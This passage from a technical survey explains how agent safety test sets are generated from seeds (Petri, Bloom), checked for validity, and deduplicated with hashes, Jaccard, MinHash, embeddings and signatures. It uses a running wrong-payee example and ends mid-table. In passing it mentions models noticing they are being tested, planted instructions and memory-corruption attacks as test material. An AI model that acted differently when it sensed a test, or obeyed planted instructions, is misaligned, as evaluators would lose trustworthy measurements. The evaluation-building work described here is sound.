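| Self-Instruct | 175 tasks | 52,445 instructions | About 300 |
| LPS-Bench | 65 scenarios | 570 cases | About 9 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 876 refined cases | 2,000 cases | About 2.3 |
| SABER | 455 detailed seeds | 716 tasks | About 1.6 |

Self-Instruct could use by far the highest ratio of generated examples to seeds because its output was training data, where errors matter less. The ratios only roughly indicate how repetitive the tests are, because the seeds range from a broad setting in LPS-Bench to a nearly finished task in SABER.

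### How Petri and Bloom use seeds

Petri creates each test during the run, whereas the projects described so far complete their tests before any agent runs. Its auditing model works from the seed's briefing to create tools, play the user and simulate the tools' results, so two runs from one seed can differ considerably.

People still write the seeds for Petri, which Anthropic released with 111 of them. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added another 70. Anthropic's researchers first list as many behaviours and situations as they can, including some that only future models might show. They draft seeds for the promising ones, then drop those that seem redundant or unclear. They try the rest on a few models, read the transcripts and revise the seeds.

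The researchers found that vague seeds led the auditing model to invent unrealistic details. Given only "test whether the agent pays the wrong supplier", for example, it would have to make up the company, the invoice and the reason for having two payees. When the researchers rewrote their seeds with more background and more varied names and places, Claude models less often showed signs of knowing they were in a test, with a median relative drop of 21.7%. Adding a filter that made the auditing model rewrite implausible turns brought the drop to 47.3%. But the more realistic scenarios also made the opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious, and some models missed them, so a lower rate of bad behaviour on the new seeds can be misleading.

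Anthropic ran each model on all 181 seeds with two different auditing models and had three judge models score every transcript, which gave 1,086 scores per model. Using several auditors and judges makes the result less dependent on the quirks of any one auditor or judge, but the scores still cover only 181 starting situations.

Bloom also generates the scenarios. Its seed is a configuration file with a description of the behaviour to test, optional example transcripts, and settings such as which models to use. One model analyses the description, and another writes detailed scenarios from it. A third acts out each scenario with the agent, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10.

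In the original version, a diversity setting controlled how many of the scenarios were new. With fifty tests and a setting of 0.2, Bloom wrote ten scenarios and made four variants of each. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that a judge model rated sets made with a higher setting as more diverse. They also compared scores among five variants of the same scenario. The scores were close together when the scenario almost always or almost never produced the behaviour, and further apart when its average score was in the middle. This is partly because of the scale, since scores can average nearly 10 only if almost all of them are high. Still, the pattern suggests that extra variants are most informative for scenarios where the agent fails only some of the time.

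Later in 2026, Anthropic combined Bloom with Petri and handed Petri's development to an evaluation nonprofit, Meridian Labs. In Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the builder sets the number of scenarios and names the variations to make of each. Five scenarios with two variations each give fifteen tests, counting the originals, and the configuration shows that these tests come from five families. One ready-made variation changes a trivial detail, such as the user's name, and another adds emotional pressure. If the agent needs tools, the generator writes one to five for each scenario.

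Meridian Labs recommends giving the generator two to five example transcripts that show different sides of the behaviour, and claims that this makes the scenarios more diverse. Zhang and colleagues found that using an example made scenarios less diverse, but they used only one at a time. With several different examples, the generator should be less likely to copy any one of them. Gupta and colleagues tested Bloom with and without examples, but to see whether it could distinguish models instructed to behave oddly from ordinary ones. It succeeded for nine of ten behaviours either way, but this result doesn't show how examples affect diversity.

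Since the generator, the examples and the settings all affect which scenarios appear, Gupta and colleagues recommend publishing the full configuration with every Bloom score. Even the same configuration can produce different scenarios when run again, so a builder who wants to compare two agents should save the scenarios from one run and use them for both.

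## Checking that each variant is still a valid test

A variant can read well and still be a broken test, because most faults lie in how the instruction, tools, data and grader fit together. Builders look for these faults with a series of checks, ranging from programs that run on every variant in seconds to trial runs on several agents, which take the most resources.

### Four ways a variant can fail

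Each row of the table is something a generator could plausibly do to the Harlow item while keeping the original grader.

| Fault | Change to the Harlow item | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard disappears | One of the two payees becomes "Harlow Stationery", which leaves a single Harlow Supplies | A correct payment counts as unsafe |
| The agent cannot reach the hazard | The new environment has no `list_payees`, and `send_payment` silently picks the first match | The agent fails over an ambiguity it had no way to see |
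| The grader no longer fits | The environment gains an `ask_accounts_team` tool, and the agent uses it to find the right account before paying | A safe payment counts as unsafe, because the grader accepts only a question to the user |
| The difficulty shifts | The invoice now sits among 600 emails, and the agent runs out of steps before it gets to the payees | The result reflects lack of skill, whichever mark the grader gives |

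The first row is the minimal-pair change made by accident, without a new grader to match.

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, set similar conditions for BackDrop, which plants everyday hazards in tasks from an older benchmark of nine simulated apps. The agent must be able to find the hazard with its tools and must already have the information needed to avoid it. Acting on the hazard must be a real violation. The agent must also have some reason to act on the hazard, a condition missing from the table. If the second payee were called "TEST ENTRY, DO NOT USE", hardly any agent would choose it, so a pass would be very weak evidence that the agent is safe.

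Faults like these are common even in well-known benchmarks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed ten popular agent benchmarks, mostly tests of ability. Seven had tasks with flaws of the kind that let an agent pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it. Seven also had flaws in their methods for judging outcomes.

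### What a program can check

In *ASEval*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2026) had three language models write harmless multi-turn tasks, which they later turned into security tests. A program checked that the setup commands were valid, that every file the user mentioned existed in the workspace, and that web addresses worked. It repaired some faulty tasks and discarded the rest. The researchers then ran each setup in an isolated environment and dropped any that failed. The finished suite has 742 harmless tasks and 1,512 security tests made from them.

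A program can also check the hazard itself if the hazard has a fixed form. For the Harlow family, the program could require two payees with the name on the invoice, two different account numbers, and no account number in the mailbox. This check would catch the first fault listed in the table across all fifty items. A scenario about hotel bookings would need its own rule. The generator could write one, but it might make the same mistake in the rule as in the scenario.

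A setup may not produce the same starting point every time it runs. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of agents in everyday software, therefore requires two builds of each environment from a clean state and compares the resulting files, calendars, reminders, notes and emails. Zhu and colleagues also warn about data left over from earlier tests. If one agent pays the Harlow invoice and the environment keeps the record, the next agent will find nothing to pay and may pass for that reason alone.

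Another easy check is to grade an agent that does nothing. Zhu and colleagues tried this on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and the empty responses scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so doing nothing counted as success. Safety tests are especially prone to this fault because often the safe choice is to take no action. Lia and Dipta dropped one scenario that an agent could pass by doing nothing, and confirmed that doing nothing would fail all 3,678 of their variants.

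### Reference runs, safe and unsafe

The Harlow item needs at least two scripted reference runs. The safe run looks up the payees and asks the user, and the grader must pass it. The unsafe run pays the first entry without asking, and the grader must fail it. If `list_payees` is missing, the safe run will crash. If only one payee is left, the "unsafe" run will pay the right supplier, which a program can detect by comparing the payment with the payee list. The variants in a reworded family share their tools, so one pair of scripts can be used for all fifty by filling in the names.

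Lia and Dipta tested their grader on 21 control runs with known outcomes, covering seven kinds of failure, and it classified all of them correctly. This is good evidence that the grader can recognise each kind of failure. But the controls cover only behaviour that the researchers anticipated, and a new variant may allow a safe action that none of them include, such as asking the accounts team.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that the grader accept every end state a successful agent could reach. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) excludes any scenario with several equally valid paths, because these led to inconsistent marks. This makes grading simpler but removes a common feature of office work. For the Harlow item, it seems better to keep the scenario and define the unsafe outcome more carefully, as a payment made before the agent has established which account is correct.

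Their benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 scenarios. One scenario they rejected shows how hard it can be to tell a broken scenario from a faulty reference run. The user asked for the refund status of all returned orders, but the order-listing tool could not filter for returns. The generator's reference run instead used four order numbers that the agent had no way of knowing. The researchers concluded that the tools could not support the request. But the agent could apparently list all the orders and look up the return status of each one. If so, the request was valid and only the reference run needed fixing.

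A model can also help show that a task is solvable. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, generated customer-service tasks from sequences of tool calls. A program first confirmed that the correct sequence ran without errors. An agent then attempted the task with those calls as hints, shuffled and with some details blanked out. It still had to get the missing details from the simulated user, so success suggested that the instructions contained enough information. Tasks that failed went back to the generator. The hints also make it less likely that a difficult but valid task will fail the check because the agent isn't good enough.

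### Using a model as reviewer

Scripts are poor at judging meaning, such as whether a user's message already gives permission for a payment, but a model can read the whole item and check for such problems. In *STAGE-Claw*, a model that neither solves nor edits the task gives it a combined score out of 100 for structure, reproducibility, grading and difficulty. Tasks that score above 80 enter the benchmark, and the others go back for repair with a list of faults. A builder who copies this method should reject any item with a broken grader, whatever its total score, because realistic difficulty doesn't make up for incorrect grading.

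The reviewer should preferably be a different model from the generator, because a model that overlooks the accounts team when it writes a grader may well do so again when it reviews one. Naik and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the scenarios, check their meaning and grade the agents. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to write scenarios and Claude Opus 4.7 to check them.

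### What human reviewers found

Jia and colleagues started with 112 scenarios written by experts, seven for each of 16 kinds of unsafe behaviour. GPT-5.4 wrote 100 more of each kind, and a filter based on model scores and fixed rules kept 60 of each 100, leaving 960 new scenarios.

Two annotators then rated 160 of the 960 scenarios from 1 to 5 on three points: whether the scenario matched its risk category, whether it was realistic, and whether its tools suited the task and offered clear safe and risky paths. An annotator passed a scenario if they rated it at least 3 ("acceptable") on all three points. Of the 320 judgments, 307 (95.9%) were passes. The annotators gave the same verdict on 147 of the 160 scenarios (91.9%).

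This agreement is weaker evidence that the scenarios are valid than it seems. There were 13 failing judgments and 13 disagreements, so the annotators never failed the same scenario. Two people who each failed six or seven of the 160 scenarios at random would also agree about 92% of the time. Nearly all the scenarios may have been sound, with the few fails reflecting personal taste, or the annotators may have missed faults. Each annotator spent two hours on the task, or 45 seconds per scenario. That is probably enough time to notice an implausible story, but not to work out whether the tools and grader allow every safe path.

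Naik and colleagues gave their reviewers more information. They ran each scenario on three agents, and at least two people then examined the full records alongside the tools, reference run and grading criteria. They kept a scenario only if both approved it. That rule would have removed 13 of Jia and colleagues' 160 scenarios (8.1%), although only 4.1% of the individual judgments were fails.

Reviewers for GuardianAgentBench explained each rejection, and the researchers used these comments to revise the generation prompts by hand over three rounds. Revising the prompt can prevent the same fault from recurring in new variants. For example, if the prompt never asks for a tool to look up payees, repairing ten variants by hand will not add that tool to the next hundred. A builder who changes the prompt should also recheck older variants for the fault that led to the change.

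### Drawing the review sample by family

Some builders review every candidate. For *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky agent behaviour without an attacker, three annotators each accepted or rejected every one of the 1,147 candidate trajectories, for a total of 3,441 judgments. Builders who can check only a sample should choose it by family, because variants of one seed often share a fault.

Suppose a set has 100 families of ten items and the builder can review 100 items. A simple random sample would miss about 35 families. Taking one random item from each family would cover them all. Taking the first 100 items in the file could cover only ten families.

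A careful reviewer can find a grading error that affects a whole family by checking a single item. Other faults, such as a missing payee, affect only one variant, and a reviewer who sees one item in ten will usually miss them. So it makes sense to run the automatic checks on every variant, have a person review one variant from each family, and review the rest of any family where that one fails. If the families differ in size, the builder should weight the review results by family size when estimating how many items in the whole set are valid.

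Jia and colleagues gave the generator all seven seeds of a category at once, so in their benchmark a category is the closest thing to a family. They sampled ten scenarios from every category, but took them in the order the filter had left them. If the filter put its highest-scoring scenarios first, the 95.9% pass rate is probably too high. Picking ten at random from each category would have avoided this doubt with no extra work.

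### Trial runs on several agents

Trial runs can show whether agents encounter the hazard and whether they can do the rest of the task. Lia and Dipta record how often the text of a planted hazard reaches the agent. This matters most for planted instructions, because an agent that never reads one can't obey it, so passing doesn't show that it would resist. In the Harlow item, however, failing to open the payee list may be the carelessness that the builder wants to detect.

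To separate unsafe behaviour from lack of skill, Lia and Dipta also run each task without any hazard. On average, their 16 models passed 69.5% of these plain versions and 31.3% of the versions with every applicable hazard. Because the models failed 30.5% of the tasks even without hazards, the hazards don't explain all the failures in the second group. A builder could use the one-payee Harlow item in the same way. If an agent can't find and pay the invoice there, its result on the two-payee item is weak evidence about its caution.

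Ma and colleagues likewise ran their 742 harmless tasks to confirm that agents could do them. Most of the 11 agents completed over 90%, and the one based on GPT-5.4 completed 85.0%. These rates make widespread setup faults unlikely, but some of the 1,512 security tests could still be faulty, since the changes that turn a harmless task into a test can introduce new faults.

Several agents are better than one for this purpose. If every agent fails an item that looks easy, the item may be impossible. If agents succeed only on the hardest items, those items may have a shortcut. Zhu and colleagues recommend inspecting such outliers. Inspection is essential because an item that every agent fails may instead have exposed a real and widespread weakness.

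### Why keeping only the failures skews the set

Having run the trials, a builder may be tempted to keep only the variants that some model fails. This produces a harder test, but it also concentrates the broken items. If a share $b$ of the variants are broken in a way that makes the agent fail, and the agent fails a share $f$ of the valid ones, the broken share after filtering is

$$\frac{b}{b+(1-b)f}$$

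Suppose 5% of 1,000 variants are broken and the agent fails 20% of the valid ones. The filter then keeps 190 valid variants and 50 broken ones, which raises the broken share from 5% to 21%. This share grows as the agent improves, and if the agent fails only 5% of the valid variants, more than half of the filtered set is broken.

Whether an agent fails a test also depends partly on chance. In Ma and colleagues' more agent-specific tests, the average agent failed 47.4% of cases at least once in three runs, but only 21.8% in all three. A filter based on a single run would keep many cases that the agent happened to fail, and the same agent would then do better on a second run without having changed.

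*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) studies this kind of filtering for ordinary language tests. It warns that the filtered set can be unduly hard for one class of models, and that its difficulty may be overstated for the model used for filtering. It also cites evidence that people often disagree about the right answers to the harder examples. In safety tests, the filter could similarly favour items where reasonable people would disagree about whether the agent should ask first.

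Filtering also reduces coverage. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that it can remove tests of skills the model already has and tends to make the set less diverse. If today's agent always handles closed accounts correctly, the filter will delete every item about them, and the builder won't notice if the next version starts sending payments to them.

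The problem is milder when people judge the difficulty. For LPS-Bench, Chen and colleagues had experts remove scenarios they considered too simple. This does not tie the set to one model's mistakes, but an agent would still fail more often on the remaining scenarios than in ordinary work. A builder who wants a hard subset can publish it separately and keep the full set of valid items for estimating failure rates.

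### Is it still worth writing items by hand?

Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote AgentHarm's tasks by hand after finding model-written ones poor and unrealistic, but they used models for some of the long text that the tools return, such as web pages and articles. A dull or slightly odd web page does a test little harm, while a mistake in the task or grader can make the result wrong.

Later generators seem to write more convincing scenarios. GPT-5.4's scenarios had a 95.9% pass rate, which would be surprising if most were unrealistic, and AgentBoundary's families also did well in human review. But the comparison with AgentHarm is only rough. Jia and colleagues measured what was left after a filter removed 40% of the candidates, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues described their experience using models to generate tasks and gave no pass rate. AgentHarm also needed openly malicious requests,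 which safety-trained models may be less willing or able to write well.

The newer results are also better evidence that the tests read well than that they work. SABER's reviewer revised 70% of its tasks despite the detailed seeds. People make such mistakes too, so hand-written tests need the same checks as generated ones. Keren and colleagues note that an audit of τ-bench found dozens of invalid tasks.

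Writing by hand is therefore most justified for the seeds and their graders, where one mistake can affect a whole family, and for small sets on harms that need expert knowledge. Keeping some hand-written items in the final set is also useful for comparison. If agents fail far more often on the generated items than on hand-written ones about the same hazards, the generated items may be harder or broken, and a reviewer should read some of the failed runs to find out which.

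## Finding and removing near-duplicates

Most validity checks cover one item at a time, so a set can pass them all and still contain the same test many times. To find repeats, a builder has to compare items with each other and decide when two are so alike that one is redundant. The table compares four items with the original Harlow seed, in which two payees share the supplier's name.

| Kind of sameness | Item compared with the seed |
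|---|---|
| Identical text | The seed itself, saved again under another file name |
| Similar wording | "Pay the outstanding invoice from Harlow Supplies today" |
| Similar meaning | "Settle the open bill from Harlow Supplies" |
| Same test | "Denby Printing keep chasing me for their money, please sort it out", with two payees called Denby Printing |

The Denby item shares hardly any words with the seed, but it has the same hazard, tools and deciding fact, which is that two payees match the name. By contrast, the two items in a minimal pair have nearly the same text but test different things. Many filters compare wording or meaning rather than the tests themselves, because text is much easier to compare.

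### Exact copies

A program can find exact copies by comparing the items' hashes, short codes that are always the same for the same text. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a collection of harmful add-ons for agents, removed 852 redundant records this way, or 10.1% of its core collection. One add-on appeared 54 times. Ignoring formatting differences merged only 23 more.

For agent tests, the hash should cover both the instruction and the environment. The one-payee and two-payee Harlow items have identical instructions, so a program that hashed only the instructions would delete one item of a minimal pair. If two items have the same instruction and environment but their graders give different results for the same run, at least one grader is wrong, and the builder should find out which before deleting either item.

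### Overlapping words

Jaccard similarity measures how much two texts overlap. The program turns each text into a set of words, then divides the number of words in both sets by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The score runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same set of words). The table shows where it goes wrong by comparing two other instructions with "Pay the outstanding invoice from Harlow Supplies". That instruction comes from the version of the Harlow item with a single payee, in which the agent should simply pay.

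| Other instruction | Words in both | Words in either | J | Same test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Settle the open bill from Harlow Supplies" | 4 | 10 | 0.40 | Yes |
| "Pay the outstanding invoice from Harlow Supplies after confirming the account" | 7 | 10 | 0.70 | No, the agent must confirm the account before it pays |

A filter that deletes any test with a similarity score above 0.60 would keep the duplicate and delete one test from a minimal pair. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to remove the duplicate would also remove the test from the minimal pair.

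Sets of single words also ignore word order. "Pay Harlow and bill Denby" and "Pay Denby and bill Harlow" score 1.00, although they are opposite instructions. Many programs therefore compare shingles, which are overlapping runs of words or characters. With two-word shingles, those sentences share only "and bill" and score 1/7, or 0.14. But in the table, the different test still scores higher than the duplicate, at 0.60 compared with 0.20.

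Shingles work well when the duplicates are near-copies. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used runs of eight characters to check 200 chat queries about chemical and biological dangers. No two queries were identical, so a hash would have found no duplicates. At a Jaccard threshold of 0.80, however, 38 queries were redundant, leaving 162. All 38 came from the ProtocolQA question set, whose 66 queries fell into 28 groups, the largest containing twelve.

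Ten of the groups had more than one query, and together they held 48 of the 200 queries. So 24% of the queries had a near-duplicate, but only 38 (19%) were redundant, because one query from each group stays. Anyone comparing duplication rates across projects needs to know which percentage each project reports.

### MinHash for very large sets

A set of $n$ items contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Two thousand tests make about two million pairs, few enough for a computer to compare directly. *SkillCenter* (2026), a library of instruction files for agents, has roughly 217,000 files, which would make more than 23 billion. It used MinHash, which estimates Jaccard similarity from a short summary of each item:

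1. Put all the words or shingles in the collection into a random order.
2. For each item, record which of its own words comes first in that order.
3. Repeat with many random orders. SkillCenter used 128, so each file had 128 recorded entries.
4. Estimate the similarity of two items as the share of entries on which they agree.

This works because, in the comparison with seven shared words out of ten, each of the ten is equally likely to come first. The two items record the same word only if the first word is one of the seven they share. The chance of that is 7/10, the Jaccard similarity. In practice, the program uses hashes instead of writing out the random orders.

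The program also needs to avoid comparing every pair of summaries. It splits each summary into bands and compares only items that agree on at least one whole band. With 16 bands of eight entries, the chance that it compares a pair with similarity $J$ is

$$1-(1-J^8)^{16}$$

This is about 95% for a pair at 0.80 and only 1% for a pair at 0.40.

SkillCenter used MinHash to compare five-word shingles and found that 24,988 files (11.5%) belonged to a near-duplicate group at a similarity threshold of 0.80. It presents this as a lower bound because MinHash estimates Jaccard similarity, which misses paraphrases. Few agent safety sets are large enough to need MinHash. Jin and colleagues' 200 queries, for example, made only 19,900 pairs, which can all be compared directly.

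### Comparing meaning

To catch paraphrases, a builder can use an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

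A score of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. "Pay the outstanding invoice" and "Settle the open bill" should score high, so embeddings can find the duplicate that Jaccard misses. But adding "after confirming the account" to an instruction keeps most of its meaning, so the new version will probably also score high against the original. Embeddings therefore do little to prevent minimal pairs like this from being removed as duplicates.

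*CREDENCE* (2026) settled on a cosine threshold of 0.92 for finding repeated factual claims. At 0.80, its filter could treat "X was born in 1921" and "X reigned from 1927" as duplicates because both are about the same person. At 0.95, it missed paraphrases such as "X said Y" and "According to X, Y".

Comparing embeddings can remove many near-duplicates from a large pool. In *SafetyFlow*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) had language model agents build a set of harmful chat prompts from a pool of about two million. The deduplication agent usually chose a cosine similarity threshold of 0.9, which left too many repeats, so the researchers set it to 0.75. The agents also tended to recommend a second pass for sentences with similar structure, but this would have taken too long on a pool that size. The final set had 23,446 prompts, compared with 46,534 without deduplication.

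Their results also show that some augmentation adds little. One agent in the system rewrote prompts in different tones and translated them into eight languages. This step raised the final total by about 9,100 prompts without deduplication, but by only about 2,100 with it. A later filter also affected these totals, but most of the added prompts seem to have been near-duplicates by the researchers' own standard.

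Embedding only the instruction of an agent test also leaves out much of the test. *AgentMercury* (2026), which generates business tasks for agents, grouped its tasks by the text of their descriptions and found that the groups did not match the kind of business. When it compared the tools available to the agent instead, tasks in billing, customer records, project management and support formed separate groups. A builder who embeds only the instruction could therefore merge tasks that require quite different actions.

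### Comparing the tests themselves

A language model can read two whole items and judge whether they are the same test. It helps to ask the model whether a careful agent would do the same thing in both, for the same reason. The model then judges the Denby item and the minimal pair correctly, provided it sees the tools and data as well as the instruction. Ma and colleagues used a judge model this way to remove harmless tasks that had the same goal, file structure or conversation flow as another task.

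Judging every pair takes a lot of work, since a thousand items make 499,500 pairs. *PROBE* (2026), which matches reports of software bugs, reduces the work by first computing six similarity scores that take little compute. It sends a pair to the judge only if at least one score reaches its threshold, and some thresholds are low, such as 0.57 for the embeddings of two descriptions. *PROBE* set the thresholds to keep all 217 duplicates that the judge had confirmed among 3,770 pairs. On separate pairs, the same thresholds kept 472 of 474 duplicates.

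Safety tests may be harder to screen than bug reports, because reports of the same fault often point to the same lines of code. The seed and the Denby item have little text in common, so a screen based on wording could drop the pair from consideration before it reaches the judge. Adding a signal for shared hazards would help keep such pairs.

The builder can get that signal from a signature, a short description of each item made from fixed fields:

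| Field | Harlow, two payees | Denby, two payees | Harlow, one payee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Ambiguous payee | Ambiguous payee | None |
| Tools | `search_email`, `list_payees`, `send_payment` | The same | The same |
| Deciding fact | Two payees match | Two payees match | One payee matches |
| Safe action | Ask | Ask | Pay |

The signatures correctly match the Harlow and Denby items that have two payees and separate the two Harlow items. But the fields need a fixed vocabulary. If the generator writes "ambiguous payee" for one item and "duplicate supplier name" for another, a program will treat the hazards as different.

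*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used signatures for tests of whether an attacker can corrupt an agent's long-term memory. Each signature listed a scenario's domain, the decision to make, the conditions under which each policy applied, and the actions. A program compared the words in each new signature with those in the signature of every accepted scenario. It rejected the new scenario if the Jaccard similarity was above 0.72 or if the decision overlapped substantially with an earlier one.

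Of 300 generated scenarios, 235 passed this and other checks. Their signatures had a mean similarity of 0.112, and the closest pair scored 0.578. Lowering the threshold from 0.72 to 0.60 would therefore have removed no more scenarios.

Despite those low scores, all 235 scenarios share one underlying structure, in which one action is right under a limited condition and another is right outside it. Pan and colleagues designed them this way to make comparisons fair, and they warn that covering many domains does not mean covering many attack goals. A word-based signature can miss structural similarity, just as an ordinary text filter can.

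Some projects combine the fields into one score. *FinCUABuild* (2026), which tests whether agents can build benchmarks for financial software, weights each structural feature and adds up the similarities. This tolerates small differences in description, but it can hide an important one. If a builder gives ten fields equal weight, a minimal pair that differs in its hazard, deciding fact and safe action still scores 0.70. A simple safeguard is never to treat two items as duplicates when their safe actions differ, whatever their score.

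### From pairs to groups

After the detector finds similar pairs, the builder groups them, usually by linking every pair above the threshold and putting all connected items in one group. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of web pages written by language models, does this for requests with a text similarity above 0.85.

Linking can join items that are not alike. Take these three instructions:

- A: "Pay the outstanding invoice from Harlow Supplies"
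- B: "Pay the outstanding invoice from Harlow Supplies after confirming the account"
- C: "Pay Harlow Supplies after confirming the account"

A and B have a Jaccard similarity of 0.70, as do B and C, but A and C score only 0.40. At a threshold of 0.60, all three fall into one group because B matches both A and C. If the builder keeps only A, the filter also deletes C and its requirement to confirm the account. In a large set, a chain like this can link supplier payments to hotel bookings through refunds, although the items at its ends have nothing important in common.

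One remedy is to require every pair within a group to pass the threshold. A and B could then form a group without C. This prevents long chains but may split real families, because the builder could just as well have grouped B with C. Another option is to read the largest groups and split them by hand, which is manageable when only a few groups are large.

Filters that compare each new item with those already accepted have a similar weakness. If A arrives first, the filter keeps A and C, but if B arrives first, it keeps only B. The size of the finished set therefore depends partly on the order the generator wrote the items in. A builder can check how much by shuffling the items and running the filter again.

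### Choosing a threshold

The similarity threshold can greatly change how repetitive a test set appears. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) checked AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful chat prompts. At a threshold of 0.99, just over 11% of the prompts had a near-duplicate, and at 0.95, over 45% did. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique.

To judge whether this was unusual, the researchers took a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that nearly 94% were unique at a threshold of 0.85. The gap was smaller for HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts. At the same threshold, 16% of its prompts had a near-duplicate, compared with 3.5% of a matching GSM8K sample.

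The comparison is good evidence that AdvBench is repetitive, but the figure at the 0.85 threshold probably overstates how many of its prompts are the same test. Harmful requests written in one style share more topics and sentence patterns than mathematics problems on varied subjects do. The result at 0.95 is more convincing because prompts that similar are less likely to match only in style. More than 11% of the set is worth keeping, even though only 11% is unique, because each group of duplicates still contributes one prompt.

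The thresholds that projects chose cover a wide range:

| Project | What it compares | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Chat queries, in eight-character runs | Jaccard | 0.80 |
| Pan and colleagues | Words in scenario signatures | Jaccard | 0.72 |
| Zhu, Tian and colleagues | Chat prompts | Cosine of embeddings | 0.75 |
| *CREDENCE* | Factual claims | Cosine of embeddings | 0.92 |

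A builder can't copy one of these thresholds, because a score of 0.80 from shared characters means something different from 0.80 from an embedding model, and two embedding models can give the same pair quite different scores. The builder has to set the threshold using pairs of tests already known to be duplicates or distinct.

*Agents-as-Peers* (2026) did a basic version of this when it checked 420 questions for overlap with public benchmarks. The researchers planted five exact copies of benchmark questions to confirm that the detector would find them. They set the threshold for similar meaning at 0.85, above 99% of observed scores, and set another threshold low so that a person would read the borderline cases. However, a detector that finds exact copies may still miss every paraphrase.

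An augmented set provides better test pairs without extra labeling, because the builder already knows that the reworded variants are duplicates and the minimal pairs are not. If the rewordings mostly score higher than the minimal pairs, a threshold between them will work. If the scores overlap heavily, as they did with Jaccard similarity in the invoice example, the builder needs a different detector. Each of these pairs comes from a single family, so a person should also label some pairs of tests from different families before the builder chooses a threshold.

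The right threshold also depends on what the builder does with flagged items. If the builder deletes them, a low threshold can remove good tests without anyone noticing. A low threshold is less risky if the builder only labels them, because mistakes are easy to reverse.

### Deleting or labelling

Deleting near-duplicates leaves fewer tests to run and stops a large group of them from dominating the average score. Golchin and Wetter also argue that one response is enough to test a model on each group of near-identical prompts. But wording can change the result, as it did for the attacks in AgentDojo, and a builder who keeps only one wording from each group can't detect such changes.

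Deletion also makes the result depend on which item the builder keeps. In a set with fifty Harlow variants and fifty unrelated items, an agent might fail forty of the Harlow variants and five of the others, for an overall failure rate of 45%. If the builder keeps one Harlow variant at random, the rate will be 11.8% if the agent fails that variant and 9.8% if it passes.

The alternative is to keep all the items, label each with its family and give every family the same total weight. Each Harlow variant then counts for one-fiftieth of an item, and the failure rate is

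$$\frac{40/50 + 5}{51} \approx 11.4\%$$

This uses all fifty results without letting them dominate the estimate. Equal weights may not match the agent's real work, though. If half of that work is paying suppliers with ambiguous names, 45% would be the better estimate of how often the agent fails.

Jin and colleagues gave less weight to their duplicates in this way and published both sets of results. The ranking of the 12 models barely changed, but some of the rates changed more. Claude Opus 4.5 refused or returned nothing for 46 of the 200 queries (23.0%), and this rate rose to 28.4% after weighting. The new rate equals 46 out of 162, so the model apparently answered every query that had a near-duplicate. The researchers write that duplication should not shift these averages in expectation, which is true only if the repeated queries are typical of the set. Duplication also makes the error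 bars too narrow.

Labels are useful when a builder tunes a safeguard on some items and tests it on the rest. If variants of one seed appear in both sets, the safeguard may do well because it was tuned on nearly the same tests. MaliciousSkillBench deletes exact copies. It also groups items more loosely by shared structure, but uses those groups only to check the data and to split it into tuning and test sets.

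It seems best to delete exact copies and label everything else. When running the whole set costs too much, the builder can run a few items from each family and keep the others in reserve. Cookie-Bench also saves a file showing which requests it merged, so anyone can check for mistakes, and a safety benchmark could easily do the same.

Each item in an augmented set needs two labels, one for the seed it came from and one for the near-duplicate group that the detector put it in. The seed label alone is not enough, because a generator can write nearly the same item from two different seeds. In AgentMercury, 8.3% of tasks had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with another task, but only 17% of those pairs came from the same environment. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found a similar pattern in BFCL, a benchmark of tool use. At a threshold of 0.70, 16.7% of its tools were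 redundant, and nearly all the repetition was between separate tasks. Among real tools published by developers, only 2.8% were redundant, and every near-duplicate came from the same server as its match.

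## Measuring diversity and coverage

Comparing tests in pairs shows which ones repeat each other, but not how varied the whole set is (its diversity) or how much of the possible unsafe behaviour it includes (its coverage). A program can compute diversity from the set alone, but measuring coverage requires an outside reference, such as a list of hazards, a record of real incidents or another benchmark.

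A test set can be diverse and still have poor coverage. For example, a generator might write a thousand payment requests that differ in supplier, sum, industry and tone, but all test for the same mistake because each involves two payees with the supplier's name.

Comparing the tests with a record of incidents would reveal the problem. Suppose a company has logged forty mistaken payments. Ten went to the wrong one of two payees with the same name, twelve went to an old account after the supplier changed banks, eight paid an invoice twice, and ten skipped an approval. The thousand requests cover only one of these causes, or 25% of the log. Adding ten items about changed bank details would raise coverage to 55%, but would barely affect most measures of diversity. The log is also incomplete, because it contains only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

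### Repeated wording

The simplest diversity measures count repetition in the text. An n-gram is a run of $n$ words. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) divides the number of different n-grams by the total number, and adds up the results for runs of one to four words:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{4}\frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

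A set that never repeats a word gets the maximum score of 4. The table compares two sets of four items using only the first term, which is for single words.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
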